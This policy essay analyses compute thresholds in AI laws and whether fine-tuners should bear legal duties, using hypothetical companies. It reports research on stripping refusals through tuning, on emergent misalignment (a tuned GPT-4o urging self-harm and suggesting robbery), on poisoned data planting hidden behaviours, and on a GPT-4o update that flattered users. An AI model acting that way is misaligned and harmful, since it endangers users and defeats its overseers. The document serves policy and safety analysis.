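Critics of fixed thresholds usually want them updated, but the right direction depends on the purpose. A legislator who wants to keep covering a particular dangerous ability has to lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient. One who wants to cover only the leading companies has to raise it as they spend more. Starting from 10²⁶, and using the threefold fall and Epoch AI's 4.6-fold growth, the two thresholds separate quickly:

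| | To keep covering the same ability | To keep pace with the largest models |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| After one year | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 4.6 × 10²⁶ |
| After two years | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 × 10²⁷ |

After two years, one threshold is about 190 times the other. Updating the number more often cannot resolve this, because no single number serves both purposes.

The disagreement matters most for small companies. Suppose Fir, a start-up with $20 million in revenue, trains a model using 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, partly by distillation. The model is about two years behind the leading models, but it can guide a novice through most of the steps of making a pathogen.

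Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act lets the Commission amend the compute threshold for reasons such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. It does this by a delegated act, which the Parliament or the member states can block. The Commission could therefore lower the threshold enough to include Fir, whose small revenue would not exempt it. But Fir could object that its model is well behind the leaders, because the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. Fir could make the same objection if the Commission tried to designate its model individually, unless the Commission could show that the model's impact was equivalent to theirs. The Act is therefore better suited to regulating a small company that catches up with the leaders than one whose model has a dangerous ability that the leaders' models have had for some time.

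California's yearly review is weaker because the Department of Technology can only recommend a lower threshold. Fir would have no duties under SB 53 until the legislature passed another law. Even then, it would have only the basic duties unless legislators also changed the revenue test.

A threshold that rises automatically with the leading models would keep the number of covered companies manageable and answer Sacks's complaint. It would also exempt Fir permanently, along with larger companies that had fallen behind. Each time the leaders built something bigger, the law would stop covering models that had seemed worrying enough to regulate a year earlier, even though those models had not changed.

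A revenue floor has a similar effect. It exempts start-ups however low the compute threshold is, so legislators can lower the threshold to keep large companies covered as they become more efficient, without burdening start-ups. But it also exempts Fir, and it would exempt Birch, whose model was trained with far more than 10²⁵ FLOP and has public weights.

### Leaving the decision to an agency

Congress could instead let an agency decide which models the rules cover. Maldonado wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, to write a definition based on capabilities relevant to the risks and update it regularly. An agency can act faster than a legislature and knows more about the technology.

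Maldonado also wants the category to stay limited to relatively few models, which may not be possible. If 300 models could help someone make a pathogen, a definition based on that capability would have to cover all 300. An agency told to meet both aims would have to choose between them, and elected legislators should probably make that choice instead.

Whether an agency can cover a case like Fir depends on the powers it receives. The FRONTIER Act would let Commerce raise the thresholds but not lower them, so Commerce could exempt companies like those Sacks worries about but could not extend the rules to Fir. Anthropic's framework would have an agency review the criteria at least once a year, with safeguards against excessive discretion. It also suggests that a capability threshold may eventually make sense, because dangerous models may become cheaper to train. The leaked draft is less flexible.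 Hashim quotes Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, arguing that a federal law displacing state safety laws should at least be able to evolve.

According to *Thoughts on SB 1047*, an early version of the California bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and any model trained with less compute that developers could expect to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP. This was meant to avoid the need for updates, since the law would have covered smaller training runs as training became more efficient. If Fir's model met the performance standard, the law would have applied despite Fir's low compute and revenue. A developer could have claimed an exemption by explaining to the state why its model could not cause massive harm.

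Under this version, a developer would have had to compare its model with one that did not exist, because no known model reached 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024. Legislators could fix that now by naming a few real models and a set of tests. They would also need to accept that the number of covered companies would grow every year, as more companies became able to match a fixed standard.

| Remedy | Start-ups with harmless models above 10²⁵ | Fir's model |
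|---|---|---|
| Commission amends the threshold | Relieved if it raises the number | Covered if it lowers the number, but Fir can argue that its model trails the leaders |
| California's yearly review | Already below the 10²⁶ threshold, unless they train larger models | Not covered without a new law |
| Threshold that follows the leading models | Exempt once they fall far enough behind | Exempt |
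| Revenue floor | Exempt from the duties it limits | Exempt |
| Agency decides | Depends on its powers | Covered only if the agency may use capability or a lower threshold, and learns what the model can do |
| Fixed standard of performance | Covered if they meet the standard | Covered if it meets the standard |

An agency or a performance standard can reach Fir only if somebody tests its model, and Fir may not know that it has built anything dangerous. A short set of compulsory tests for cheaper models would help to find such cases, while the full duties could remain with large developers and the developers of any model that failed. This would not deal with models whose weights are already public or whose developers are abroad.

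For abilities that later spread to cheaper models, the main value of regulating the largest developers is early warning. Their tests may show that an ability is coming before small companies can afford it. Anthropic's framework pairs its rules for developers with public spending on disease surveillance, medical stockpiles and stronger infrastructure, and warns that these take years to build. If the compute needed for an ability falls to a third each year, governments would have about two years between when it first appears at 10²⁶ FLOP and when it can be reached at 10²⁵, and less if a developer published the weights.

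## How much tuning can change a model's risk

Elm, the twelve-person company, tuned Birch's model with about 1/80,000 of the compute Birch used to train it. Before placing duties on companies like Elm, a lawmaker would want to know whether so little extra training can make a model much more dangerous.

Tuning can add an ability, such as finding flaws in software. Someone can also use it to deliberately remove safeguards, so that the model stops refusing requests for help with a weapon. A company can also weaken the safeguards by accident while tuning for something harmless. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, point out that even a well-meaning tuner can raise the risk, because a skill learned for honest work may be just as useful for harm. There is strong evidence that tuning can remove safeguards, but much weaker evidence that it can add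 dangerous abilities.

### What tuning can add

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, made an early attempt to measure added ability. They reviewed ways of improving a finished model, including tuning, better prompts and access to tools. Since tests of different skills use different units, they converted each improvement into training compute:

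compute-equivalent gain = compute an unimproved model would need to do as well ÷ compute used to train the improved model

If a tuned model that took 10²⁴ FLOP to train matches an untuned one that took 5 × 10²⁴, the gain is 5. Most of the techniques they reviewed had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. Tuning usually took less than 1% of the original training compute, though there were exceptions:

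| What the tuning taught the model | Compute-equivalent gain | Tuning compute, as a share of the original training |
|---|---|---|
| To use a calculator, search engine and other tools | More than 20 on tests of facts, maths and dates | About 0.1% |
| To write programs, by practising on puzzles it had made up | More than 22 on a programming test | About 0.04% |
| To imitate a larger model's detailed answers | About 10 on a range of tests | About 2.5% |
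| Science and maths, from carefully cleaned papers | About 5 in science, more than 67 in maths | About 10% |

Suppose somebody tunes Fir's model, which took 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, using another 1% of that compute, and achieves a gain of 5 in one skill. The model now performs in that skill like one trained with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, four times the EU threshold. A regulator would count only 8.08 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is still below the threshold.

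The figures are rough because Davidson and colleagues took them from papers by other researchers, who had reason to choose tests that made their techniques look good. A large gain can also mean only that extra training compute barely helps on a particular test. When a model was tuned to follow instructions, they calculated a gain of more than 3,900 at that task but found no gain on many other language tests. Many of the improvements were narrow. For example, a model that learns to use a calculator gets better only at problems that involve arithmetic.

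These results are also a weaker guide to what Elm could do today, because developers now do much of this training themselves before they release a model. A company that tunes a finished reasoning model therefore has less left to gain. One that can use as much compute as Cursor did on its coding model may still achieve a lot, but few can afford that much.

Davidson and colleagues recommended treating a model's test results as the least it can do, and applying precautions before its capabilities become dangerous. At the time, for example, Anthropic counted a model as passing a dangerous task if it succeeded in one attempt out of ten. The advice is sensible, especially for a developer about to publish weights.

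### Removing safeguards on purpose

A model that refuses to explain something may still contain the information needed to do so. Tuning that stops the refusals therefore doesn't have to add any information, which helps explain why removing refusals is so much easier than adding an ability.

In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report that people have tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Researchers have tried to design safeguards that survive tuning, but when other teams tested them, the best withstood only several hundred steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make undoing them a lot of work.

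Some of the resulting harm is well documented. Modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. There is less evidence of harm from text models. Researchers have found versions tuned for malicious tasks, but the number of versions without safeguards is a poor measure of harm, since people may also want them for fiction or security research. Nobody can reliably measure how often people use downloaded models or what they use them for.

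### OpenAI's worst case

Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a skilled attacker could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical expertise and at least $1 million for computing, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They made a version that refused almost nothing and was about as capable as before. They then tuned the model further for biology, with a web browser, and separately for cybersecurity, using hacking puzzles.

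The researchers compared the results with o3, one of OpenAI's best closed models at the time, and with open-weight models from three Chinese developers. They also wanted to know whether tuning could raise gpt-oss to the risk level OpenAI calls "High". In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

In biology, the tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and did worse on the others. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. It did better than human experts at answering long written questions, but worse at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. Most of the improvement came from the model no longer refusing and from the web browser. On one test the released version scored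 zero because it refused to answer, so a regulator who tested only that version would have learned nothing about the model's knowledge of biology.

In cybersecurity, tuning made little difference. Scores on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and every version did worse than o3. None of the models could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints. They mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing time badly or stopping too soon, and tuning on a few hundred hacking puzzles did not fix these problems.

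OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that the tuned model did not reach the High level in either field, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The company had an interest in this result because it wanted to release the model. But it also used its best training methods, which few attackers could match, and published the study's limits. Wallace and colleagues concede that they used fairly little training data and basic tools, so someone else might be able to make the model more capable.

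Wallace and colleagues did not tune the Chinese models they compared with gpt-oss. Tuning would probably have raised those models' scores, which makes the finding that gpt-oss added little to the existing danger more convincing. But without that tuning, the study does not show how dangerous the Chinese models could become. Wallace and colleagues also warn that if each release is compared only with earlier ones, a series of open models could eventually reach a dangerous level through small increases in capability, without any single release adding much.

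The result is also old. OpenAI was already treating one of its closed products as High in biology, and open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months. Today's open models need their own tests, but developers rarely publish any. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported running such tests before release. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls these tests necessary because a developer that publishes weights has to plan for many modified versions of its model.

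Even good tests of this kind fall well short of measuring harm. OpenAI's biology tests were mostly harmless questions about skills an attacker would need, and nobody had to make anything in a laboratory. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that accuracy on written tasks may not predict success in the laboratory, and that scores can be too high if similar questions were in the training data. A more direct study would give novices harmless laboratory tasks, with some people using the original model and others a tuned one, and compare how far they got. It still could not show how many people would attempt an attack.

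### Leaving the knowledge out

Safeguards added after training mostly suppress a model's dangerous knowledge without removing it. A developer could instead remove dangerous material from the training data, which would leave less for later tuning to restore.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. For some models, they first removed documents that might teach biology relevant to weapons. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. They found no loss of general ability from filtering, and their most elaborate filter used less than 1% of the compute needed for training.

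They then tuned the models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models still did poorly on questions about that material, and resisted more than ten times as much tuning as models with the best safeguards added after training. Tuning on unrelated encyclopaedia articles quickly undid the added safeguards but had no effect on the filtered models.

This is the best evidence that an upstream developer can limit what tuners do later. But 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the models' training data, and the longest tuning runs took about 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues accept that an attacker could easily afford to keep tuning. They think good data would be harder to get, since the harmless research dataset they used, together with related tests, cost more than $200,000 to make.

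The filtered models could also use the missing information if somebody supplied it, for example in a scientific paper. Filtering seems to work for detailed knowledge but not for attitudes. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, the resulting models did not reliably resist producing it. In cybersecurity, a filter might remove much of what defenders need, because attackers and defenders rely on similar skills.

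It is also unclear how well filtering training data works on large models. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of material from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training, but Wallace and colleagues found that the model was about as good at biology as its general ability would suggest. O'Brien and colleagues filtered much more thoroughly, but their models were small and they tested them mainly with multiple-choice questions. Testing whether thoroughness explains the difference in results would require repeating O'Brien and colleagues' experiment on a leading model.

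### Damage by accident

The medical-software company that tunes Llama on discharge notes might weaken the model's safeguards without meaning to. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that two small models complied with more harmful requests after tuning on ordinary maths problems, computer code or examples of positive and negative opinions. The paper treats this as a kind of forgetting, which better training methods can reduce. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), models that had refused every harmful request in a test complied with more than half after tuning on just 100 harmless examples. This happened even when the researchers chose examples that conflicted relatively little with the safety training.

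This may hardly matter for a tool that only summarises hospital records, because doctors are unlikely to ask it about weapons. It matters more for a chatbot open to the public. In either case, the company probably wouldn't notice unless it repeated the safety tests after tuning, which costs far less than building the product.

Tuning a model on a narrow task can unintentionally make it behave badly much more broadly, an effect called emergent misalignment. In 2025, researchers reported that after they tuned GPT-4o to answer programming requests with code that contained security flaws, it began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it told some users to electrocute themselves.

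Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect by tuning models on bad advice about health, law and other subjects. GPT-4o tuned on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested a bank robbery when asked for ways to make money quickly. Tuning on correct advice did not have this effect. When they mixed good and bad data, the behaviour appeared once about a quarter of the health advice was wrong, or three quarters of the code was insecure.

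Training on another 120 examples, this time of secure code, almost eliminated the malicious answers, though some other bad behaviour did not fully return to its original level. Most of the experiments used data that researchers had deliberately made wrong, and ordinary text written by people had much weaker effects. An honest company with reasonably accurate data therefore has little reason to expect that tuning will make its model malicious.

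Studies from 2026 helped explain the effect, though researchers still disagree about its cause. Wang and colleagues thought bad data strengthened a villainous character the model had learned from its original training text. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues supported this in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) by tracing the relevant patterns inside models to web pages with stories about villains and domination.

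Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that a tuned model behaved worst on questions that the original model represented as similar to the tuning data, and they reject the idea that the whole model becomes malicious. The correlation between distance from that data and bad behaviour averaged −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect negative relationship. Changing only the format, for example by turning medical advice into computer code, cut the effect by about half. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that the damage was uneven and partly predictable before tuning. If so, a tuner could concentrate its tests on the questions most likely to go wrong.

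Earlier estimates of how often models misbehave are less reliable than they look. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) note that these estimates often relied on about fifty questions or fewer, sometimes fewer than ten, and often varied with which AI model judged the answers. They tested eight models and 13 sets of tuning data with 3,202 questions covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and dangerous advice. Two models with the same overall score could misbehave in different ways, so a law that required only an overall score would miss those differences.

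They also tuned comparison models on good answers to the same prompts, and these showed almost no increase in bad behaviour. This seems to conflict with the finding that 100 harmless examples can disrupt refusals, since some of the questions tested whether models would help with dangerous requests. The two studies tuned their models differently, which may explain the different results. Until somebody tests that directly, it is safer to say that harmless tuning can weaken safeguards than that it usually does.

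### A tuning service and a download

Suppose Alder keeps its weights private but lets customers tune its model through an online service. A customer uploads examples, Alder trains the model on its own computers, and the customer can use the tuned model without receiving the weights. Alder can check who the customer is, inspect the examples, test the tuned model, filter its answers and close the account.

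These checks are far from perfect. In several of the experiments, researchers weakened a model's safeguards through companies' own tuning services, and Casper and colleagues list detecting disguised harmful data as an unsolved problem. Harmful data can also look innocent. One dataset that causes emergent misalignment consists of unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found that tainted data with little or no effect by itself could give a model a hidden behaviour when researchers mixed it with clean data.

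Alder would therefore do better to test the tuned model as well as read the data. It could also examine the model's internal activity. Wang and colleagues found a warning sign there in GPT-4o when only 5% of the tuning data was bad, before their tests of its behaviour showed anything wrong. If Alder misses a problem at first, it can still withdraw the model, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when it replaced an update to GPT-4o that flattered users too much and encouraged self-harm.

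Birch can't do any of this for the weights it has published. It doesn't know who has tuned them or with what data, and a user can switch off any separate filter Birch supplied. It also can't recall the copies, and there may be millions of them. Casper and colleagues counted more than three million downloads a month of the larger gpt-oss model.

Researchers can sometimes work out from a tuned model's weights which model it came from. This could help an investigator trace a model after an incident, if they could get the weights. Developers can also put a hidden mark in the weights, but *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* notes that further tuning can weaken or remove it.

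## Whether those who tune models should have duties of their own

Elm could retest its version of Birch's model and repair any safeguards it had weakened, while Birch couldn't because it doesn't know that Elm's version exists. This is the simplest argument for giving tuners legal duties. But most tuners are small, there are thousands of them, and the few who intend harm are unlikely to comply.

Williams and colleagues compare three ways to handle the modification of models by downstream developers. Lawmakers could place duties on those developers, require upstream developers to limit what tuning can do, or pass no new rules and rely on guidance and ordinary liability. These approaches can work together, and all three assume that some law already covers the upstream developers.

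### Duties on tuners

If the law covers only upstream developers, nobody may be responsible for some dangerous models. *The regulation of fine-tuning*, by Hacker and Holweg, describes an organisation that tunes a powerful model on hate speech from an internet forum. The original developer did not do the tuning and may never hear of it, and a hateful chatbot is not one of the EU AI Act's high-risk uses, so nobody has to assess the new model unless the tuner has duties.

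A duty on the tuner would let a regulator act without waiting for the original developer. Honest companies would also know what the law requires of them. Even a duty to register would help, because governments know little about who tunes which models. Williams and colleagues list heavier duties, such as testing the modified model, restoring safeguards and reporting incidents. They suggest that a tuner could often show that its version stays within the limits the original developer had already tested, which would be much cheaper than a full assessment.

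The main difficulty is the number of tuners. By early 2025 the Hugging Face platform hosted more than 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others. Microsoft's service for using and tuning OpenAI's models grew from about 1,000 organisations to 18,000 during 2023. An office the size of the EU's, which has 145 staff, could examine very few of these. Small companies would also be least able to afford the paperwork, and some might leave the market or ignore the law.

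Many tuners couldn't do the work well either. A company that tunes a model through an online service never sees the weights and may not know how the safeguards work. If thousands of companies had to write safety cases (structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough), there might not be enough experts to write or check them.

### Enforcement and open weights

Opponents can argue that a rule on tuning would cost honest companies such as Elm money, including legal fees, without stopping people willing to break it. Someone who wants a model without safeguards can download Birch's weights, tune them on rented chips and post the result under a false name from another country.

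The objection is right about people who tune a model and keep it to themselves, since no regulator will see them do it. It is weaker for those who publish, because they usually want others to find their version and so put it on a well-known hosting site, which could remove it after a complaint. Williams and colleagues leave open whether the law should cover such sites. Regulators could also enforce a rule against companies that sell tuned models openly, even if it never reached hobbyists. Criminal law often forbids things people can do at home. In early 2025, for example, the British government proposed an offence covering AI models optimised to make images of child sexual abuse.

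The other worry is that the rules would discourage open-weight development. People value open models largely because they can change them. If companies had to register and test when they tuned a downloaded model, while the operator of a closed service handled both for its customers, many would choose the closed service. Researchers who remove safeguards to study them might also break the law. These are good arguments against a rule for everyone who tunes a model, but they are much weaker against a rule that covers only a small group.

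### Duties on the original developer

Lawmakers could instead make Alder, which keeps its weights private and runs a tuning service, responsible for what its customers do to the model. Alder could check who they are, look for weapons-related training data and cut off anyone who breaks its terms. The law could also require extra checks before a customer used more than, say, 10% of the original training compute. Many developers already do some of this.

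It is also efficient, because one company acts instead of thousands. Hacker and Holweg make a similar argument for upstream duties in general, using the "least-cost avoider" principle from law and economics, which places a duty on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply.

Birch cannot take most of these measures once its weights are public. Before then, it can test what tuning might do, filter its training data and decide whether to publish at all. A strict duty to prevent harmful tuning would push Birch towards keeping its weights private, so this approach may discourage open models more than duties on tuners would.

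Even Alder might respond badly. The easiest way to comply would be to forbid most tuning, which would hurt honest customers and strengthen Alder's position in the market. It might also store customers' conversations for long periods to prove it was monitoring them. If the law barred Alder from training on certain data, it could try setting up a subsidiary to do the tuning, although the law could hold whoever controlled the work responsible.

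Williams and colleagues also suggest that developers leave a safety margin for later modifications, but it is hard to know how large to make it. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, an outside study for the European Commission's research centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) found no available technique for predicting the most that a given amount of tuning could change a model's behaviour. They doubted that one would appear soon. A developer therefore has to tune the model and see how its behaviour changes, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

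In Europe, a developer that forbade tuning would also lose the exemption from some documentation duties, because the European Commission treats a licence as free and open only if anyone may modify the model. The developer could still forbid narrowly defined dangerous uses without losing the exemption. Models with systemic risk never qualify for it, so a ban on tuning would have this drawback only for less capable models.

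### Guidance and ordinary liability

A government that wanted no new rules could publish advice. It might advise tuners to choose well-documented models and retest them after risky changes, and advise upstream developers to supply suitable tests. Publishing advice is cheap and lets officials try out requirements before making them compulsory. Courts might also use the advice to decide whether a company had taken reasonable care. But companies would not have to follow it, and very small ones might never hear of it.

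Liability law already applies to tuners. It deals only with harm that has happened, so companies don't pay for risks that never materialize, and legislators don't have to list every danger in advance. A tuner may find it harder than the original developer to claim that a harm was unforeseeable, because the tuner knows what its product is for. Hacker and Holweg argue that a company that substantially modifies a model becomes a "manufacturer" under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive and may have to pay for harm caused by defects.

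A victim would still have to prove where the fault came from. If someone has kept a copy of the original model, as Hacker and Holweg recommend, an expert can ask both versions the same questions. If only Elm's version gives the harmful answer, the tuning probably caused the fault.

Liability does little to prevent the worst harms. A twelve-person company could not pay for the damage from an epidemic, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it little more reason to prevent one than to prevent a much smaller accident. That threat is even weaker for an anonymous hobbyist.

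### Generic medicines and aircraft

Regulators in other industries have long dealt with companies that copy or alter another company's product. In the United States, the maker of a generic medicine has to show that the medicine has the same active ingredient, form and strength as the original. In the EU and Britain, a company only has to notify the regulator of a minor change to an approved medicine, but needs approval for a change that could affect safety or effectiveness.

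Aviation has a similar system. A firm that wants to fit fuel-saving wing tips to an approved aircraft needs a supplemental certificate. It must test how the change affects the whole aircraft, since a sound part can still make a plane unsafe. If the redesign is extensive enough, the authorities treat the result as a new aircraft.

Williams and colleagues conclude from this that a regulator should judge a modification by its effect on the whole product and should ask more of those who make major changes. Both conclusions seem right for AI. But Elm tunes Birch's model because it wants the model to behave differently, so the law could require the tuned model to match the original on safety tests but not in the rest of its behavior. Medicines and aircraft also need approval before anyone can sell them, and neither the EU nor any American state requires that for AI models. It would be strange to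 require Elm to get approval to change a model that Birch had released without approval.

A tuning service more closely resembles a chemical supplier. EU law requires chemical suppliers to check that buyers have a legitimate reason to purchase certain ingredients of explosives, and to report suspicious orders. Alder could do much the same with its customers, but Birch has no orders to check.

### Picking out a few tuners

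If most tuners are harmless, the law needs a way to identify those who are not. Williams and colleagues want a criterion that tracks risk, is easy to measure, is hard to evade and does not cover too many people, but none they consider meets all four conditions.

| Criterion | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| The tuner's size | Easy to check | A poor guide to risk |
| Compute, data or money used for tuning | Fairly easy to measure | Misses cheap changes, and a tuner can stop just below the line |
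| Tuning on weapons-related data | Aimed at dangerous changes | Hard to separate from ordinary biology |
| Changes to safeguards | A good guide to some risks | Does not show how large the change was |
| Gains in ability | Closer to the risk itself | Nobody can measure them until after the tuning |
| Training compute of the original model | Concentrates on capable models | Ignores what the tuner did |

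They recommend starting with voluntary guidance. Any law on upstream developers should also require them to consider how others might modify their models. Governments would then watch for harm from modified models and add duties for a few tuners if the other measures were not enough.

They sketch a law that would cover only tuners of already regulated models, and only if they knowingly made a significant change to the safeguards or had another reason to think the risk had become unacceptable. Such a reason might be a warning from the original developer, a large gain in a dangerous skill or the use of a great deal of compute. These tuners would have to register, and then show that the risk was still acceptable or that they had dealt with it.

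Elm would probably have no duties under this plan, but a hobbyist who stripped the refusals from Birch's model and posted the result would. Because anyone could download his version, he could hardly show that he had dealt with the risk, so the rule would nearly ban him from publishing it. Williams and colleagues suggest a possible exemption where the original developer has shown that the model is not dangerous even without its safeguards. This would protect many novelists and security researchers, and give developers a good reason to test their models without safeguards.

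The plan has two problems. First, a company that accidentally breaks a safeguard and never tests for it has not "knowingly" changed anything, so the rule rewards companies for not testing. Second, waiting for evidence of harm is reasonable for fake images, which are already common, but bad for biological weapons, where the first clear case could be a catastrophe. In 2025, Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verifiable cases of harm from modified models of any kind.

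### The line in SB 1047

SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, assigned responsibility for a tuned model according to the amount of tuning. Under the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a company that tuned a covered model would have had the same duties as one that trained a covered model from scratch if the tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and the computing cost more than $10 million. Otherwise, the original developer would have stayed responsible, as the blogger thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047* explains. A California Assembly analysis of an earlier version mentions only the compute figure, so legislators seem to have added the cost test later.

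At the rental prices Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024, 3 × 10²⁵ operations cost about $21 million, so the compute test would have decided most cases at first. If prices fell by a factor of 1.3 a year, the same amount of compute would cost less than $10 million after about three years. From then on, the cost test would have let tuners use more compute each year without becoming responsible.

Elm used 12,500 times less compute than this threshold, so Birch would have been responsible for Elm's version. Birch would have had to explain in its safety plan how its tests allowed for later modifications, and to take reasonable care that modified versions did not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. However, under the bill, the shutdown capability covered only copies that the developer controlled, and harms counted only if the developer's own actions, such as releasing the model, had caused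 or materially enabled them. Even so, nobody knew what reasonable care would mean for weights that thousands of strangers could tune, and a cautious developer might have decided not to publish them.

The bill also had a drafting fault. Its definition of a modified version included tuned copies only if the tuning stayed within the compute limit and cost more than $10 million. Read literally, the definition left out nearly every tuned model, including Elm's. Legislators almost certainly meant to include cheap tuning, and thezvi read the bill that way, but Birch's lawyers could have argued for the literal reading.

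### The EU's one-third rule

Under its guidelines of July 2025, the European Commission treats a company as the provider of a modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a practical sign of such a change, it looks for tuning that used more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, the line is

(3.8 × 10²⁵) ÷ 3 ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

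The medical-software company's tuning on a billion tokens, at about 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, is some 5,000 times below the line.

A company may not know how much compute went into the original model, and may have no way to estimate it. The Commission then replaces the line with a third of one of its general thresholds:

- for a model with systemic risk, a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- for any other general-purpose model, a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP.

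These fallback figures are stricter for nearly every model, since most used more than the minimum compute for their class. A company that could not find out Llama's training compute would reach the threshold after about 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 5.2 trillion. This gives tuners a reason to ask the original developer for the actual figure.

The Commission's first draft was far stricter. It set the threshold at roughly 3 × 10²¹ FLOP regardless of the original model's size, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Office Clarifies Key Obligations for AI Models*. The medical-software company would have been just below that threshold, but would have crossed it with 1.4 billion tokens. The final threshold for Llama is about 4,000 times higher.

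The Commission chose a relative line because the same tuning data takes more compute on a larger model, so a fixed figure would penalise people who tune large models. But a relative line can also exempt a very large developer. Suppose Cedar, the company that spends $2 billion a year on AI research, tunes Birch's model using 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is six times the systemic-risk threshold for a newly trained model. Because Birch's model took 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, Cedar has used less than a third of the original compute and would normally have no provider's duties. The Commission could still decide that the change was significant, because the one-third figure is only an indication.

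If Cedar used 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP to modify the model, it would become a provider. Its documentation would need to cover only the modification, and its copyright policy and training summary would need to cover only the data it had added. But because Birch's model has systemic risk, the Commission would presume that Cedar's version does too, so Cedar would have to notify the Commission and take on the additional duties. The Commission thinks Birch could not reasonably have foreseen the effects of such a large change. By the same reasoning, it may expect Birch to foresee the effects of smaller ones.

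The rule does not apply to the original developer. If Alder used half of its original compute on further training, the Commission would treat the result as the same model, and Alder would have to update its documents and keep assessing the risks. The draft differed here too, and would have let a developer's own changes create a new model, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The final approach spares Alder from starting again with each update and gives up little oversight, because Alder already has duties throughout the model's life.

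It is less clear who has modified a model when a customer uses Alder's tuning service. The European Commission decides case by case and says that control of the weights may be an important factor, which would suggest that Alder is the modifier. Under later guidance, the AI Office also considers who has operational control of the resulting system, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

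Cedar might also tune the model twice, using 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in January and the same again in June. Each round would fall below the line, but the total would exceed it. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the guidelines do not settle whether the two amounts should be added together, though both the Act and the guidelines elsewhere take into account a model's whole life and its cumulative compute.

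A similar gap exists just below the systemic-risk threshold. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and another tunes it with 2 × 10²⁴, the total passes 10²⁵, but neither company has crossed the threshold that applies to it. Hacker and Holweg report that the draft would have made the tuner a provider in this case. They approved because it would have stopped companies from avoiding the duties by dividing the work. The final guidelines omit this provision.

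### Small changes with large effects

The proposals differ enormously in how much tuning they allow, but all of them would exempt the medical-software company.

| Line | Tuning compute, in FLOP | Tokens needed for a model of Llama's size |
|---|---|---|
| EU draft of April 2025 | About 3.3 × 10²¹ | 1.4 billion |
| An example from Williams and colleagues, a tenth of the threshold for the original model (here the EU's) | 10²⁴ | 410 billion |
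| EU fallback for a model with systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.4 trillion |
| EU one-third rule, for Llama | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 5.2 trillion |
| SB 1047 | 3 × 10²⁵ | 12 trillion |

This is a good result if it takes a lot of tuning to change a model's risk substantially. That is partly true for new abilities. Cursor, for example, used so much reinforcement learning on its coding model that it would probably exceed the EU threshold if the rule applied to it.

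It is false for safeguards. Researchers have weakened models' refusals with as few as 100 examples. If 100 examples of 500 tokens, each used three times, were enough to do this to Llama, the tuning would take 3.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, about 35 million times less than the one-third line. A line low enough to cover that tuning would also cover almost everyone who has ever tuned a large model. Moving the line can't fix this, because tuning a harmless customer-service bot may take far more compute than tuning a model to help with weapons. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) list tuning first among the gaps in laws based on training compute, ahead of distillation.

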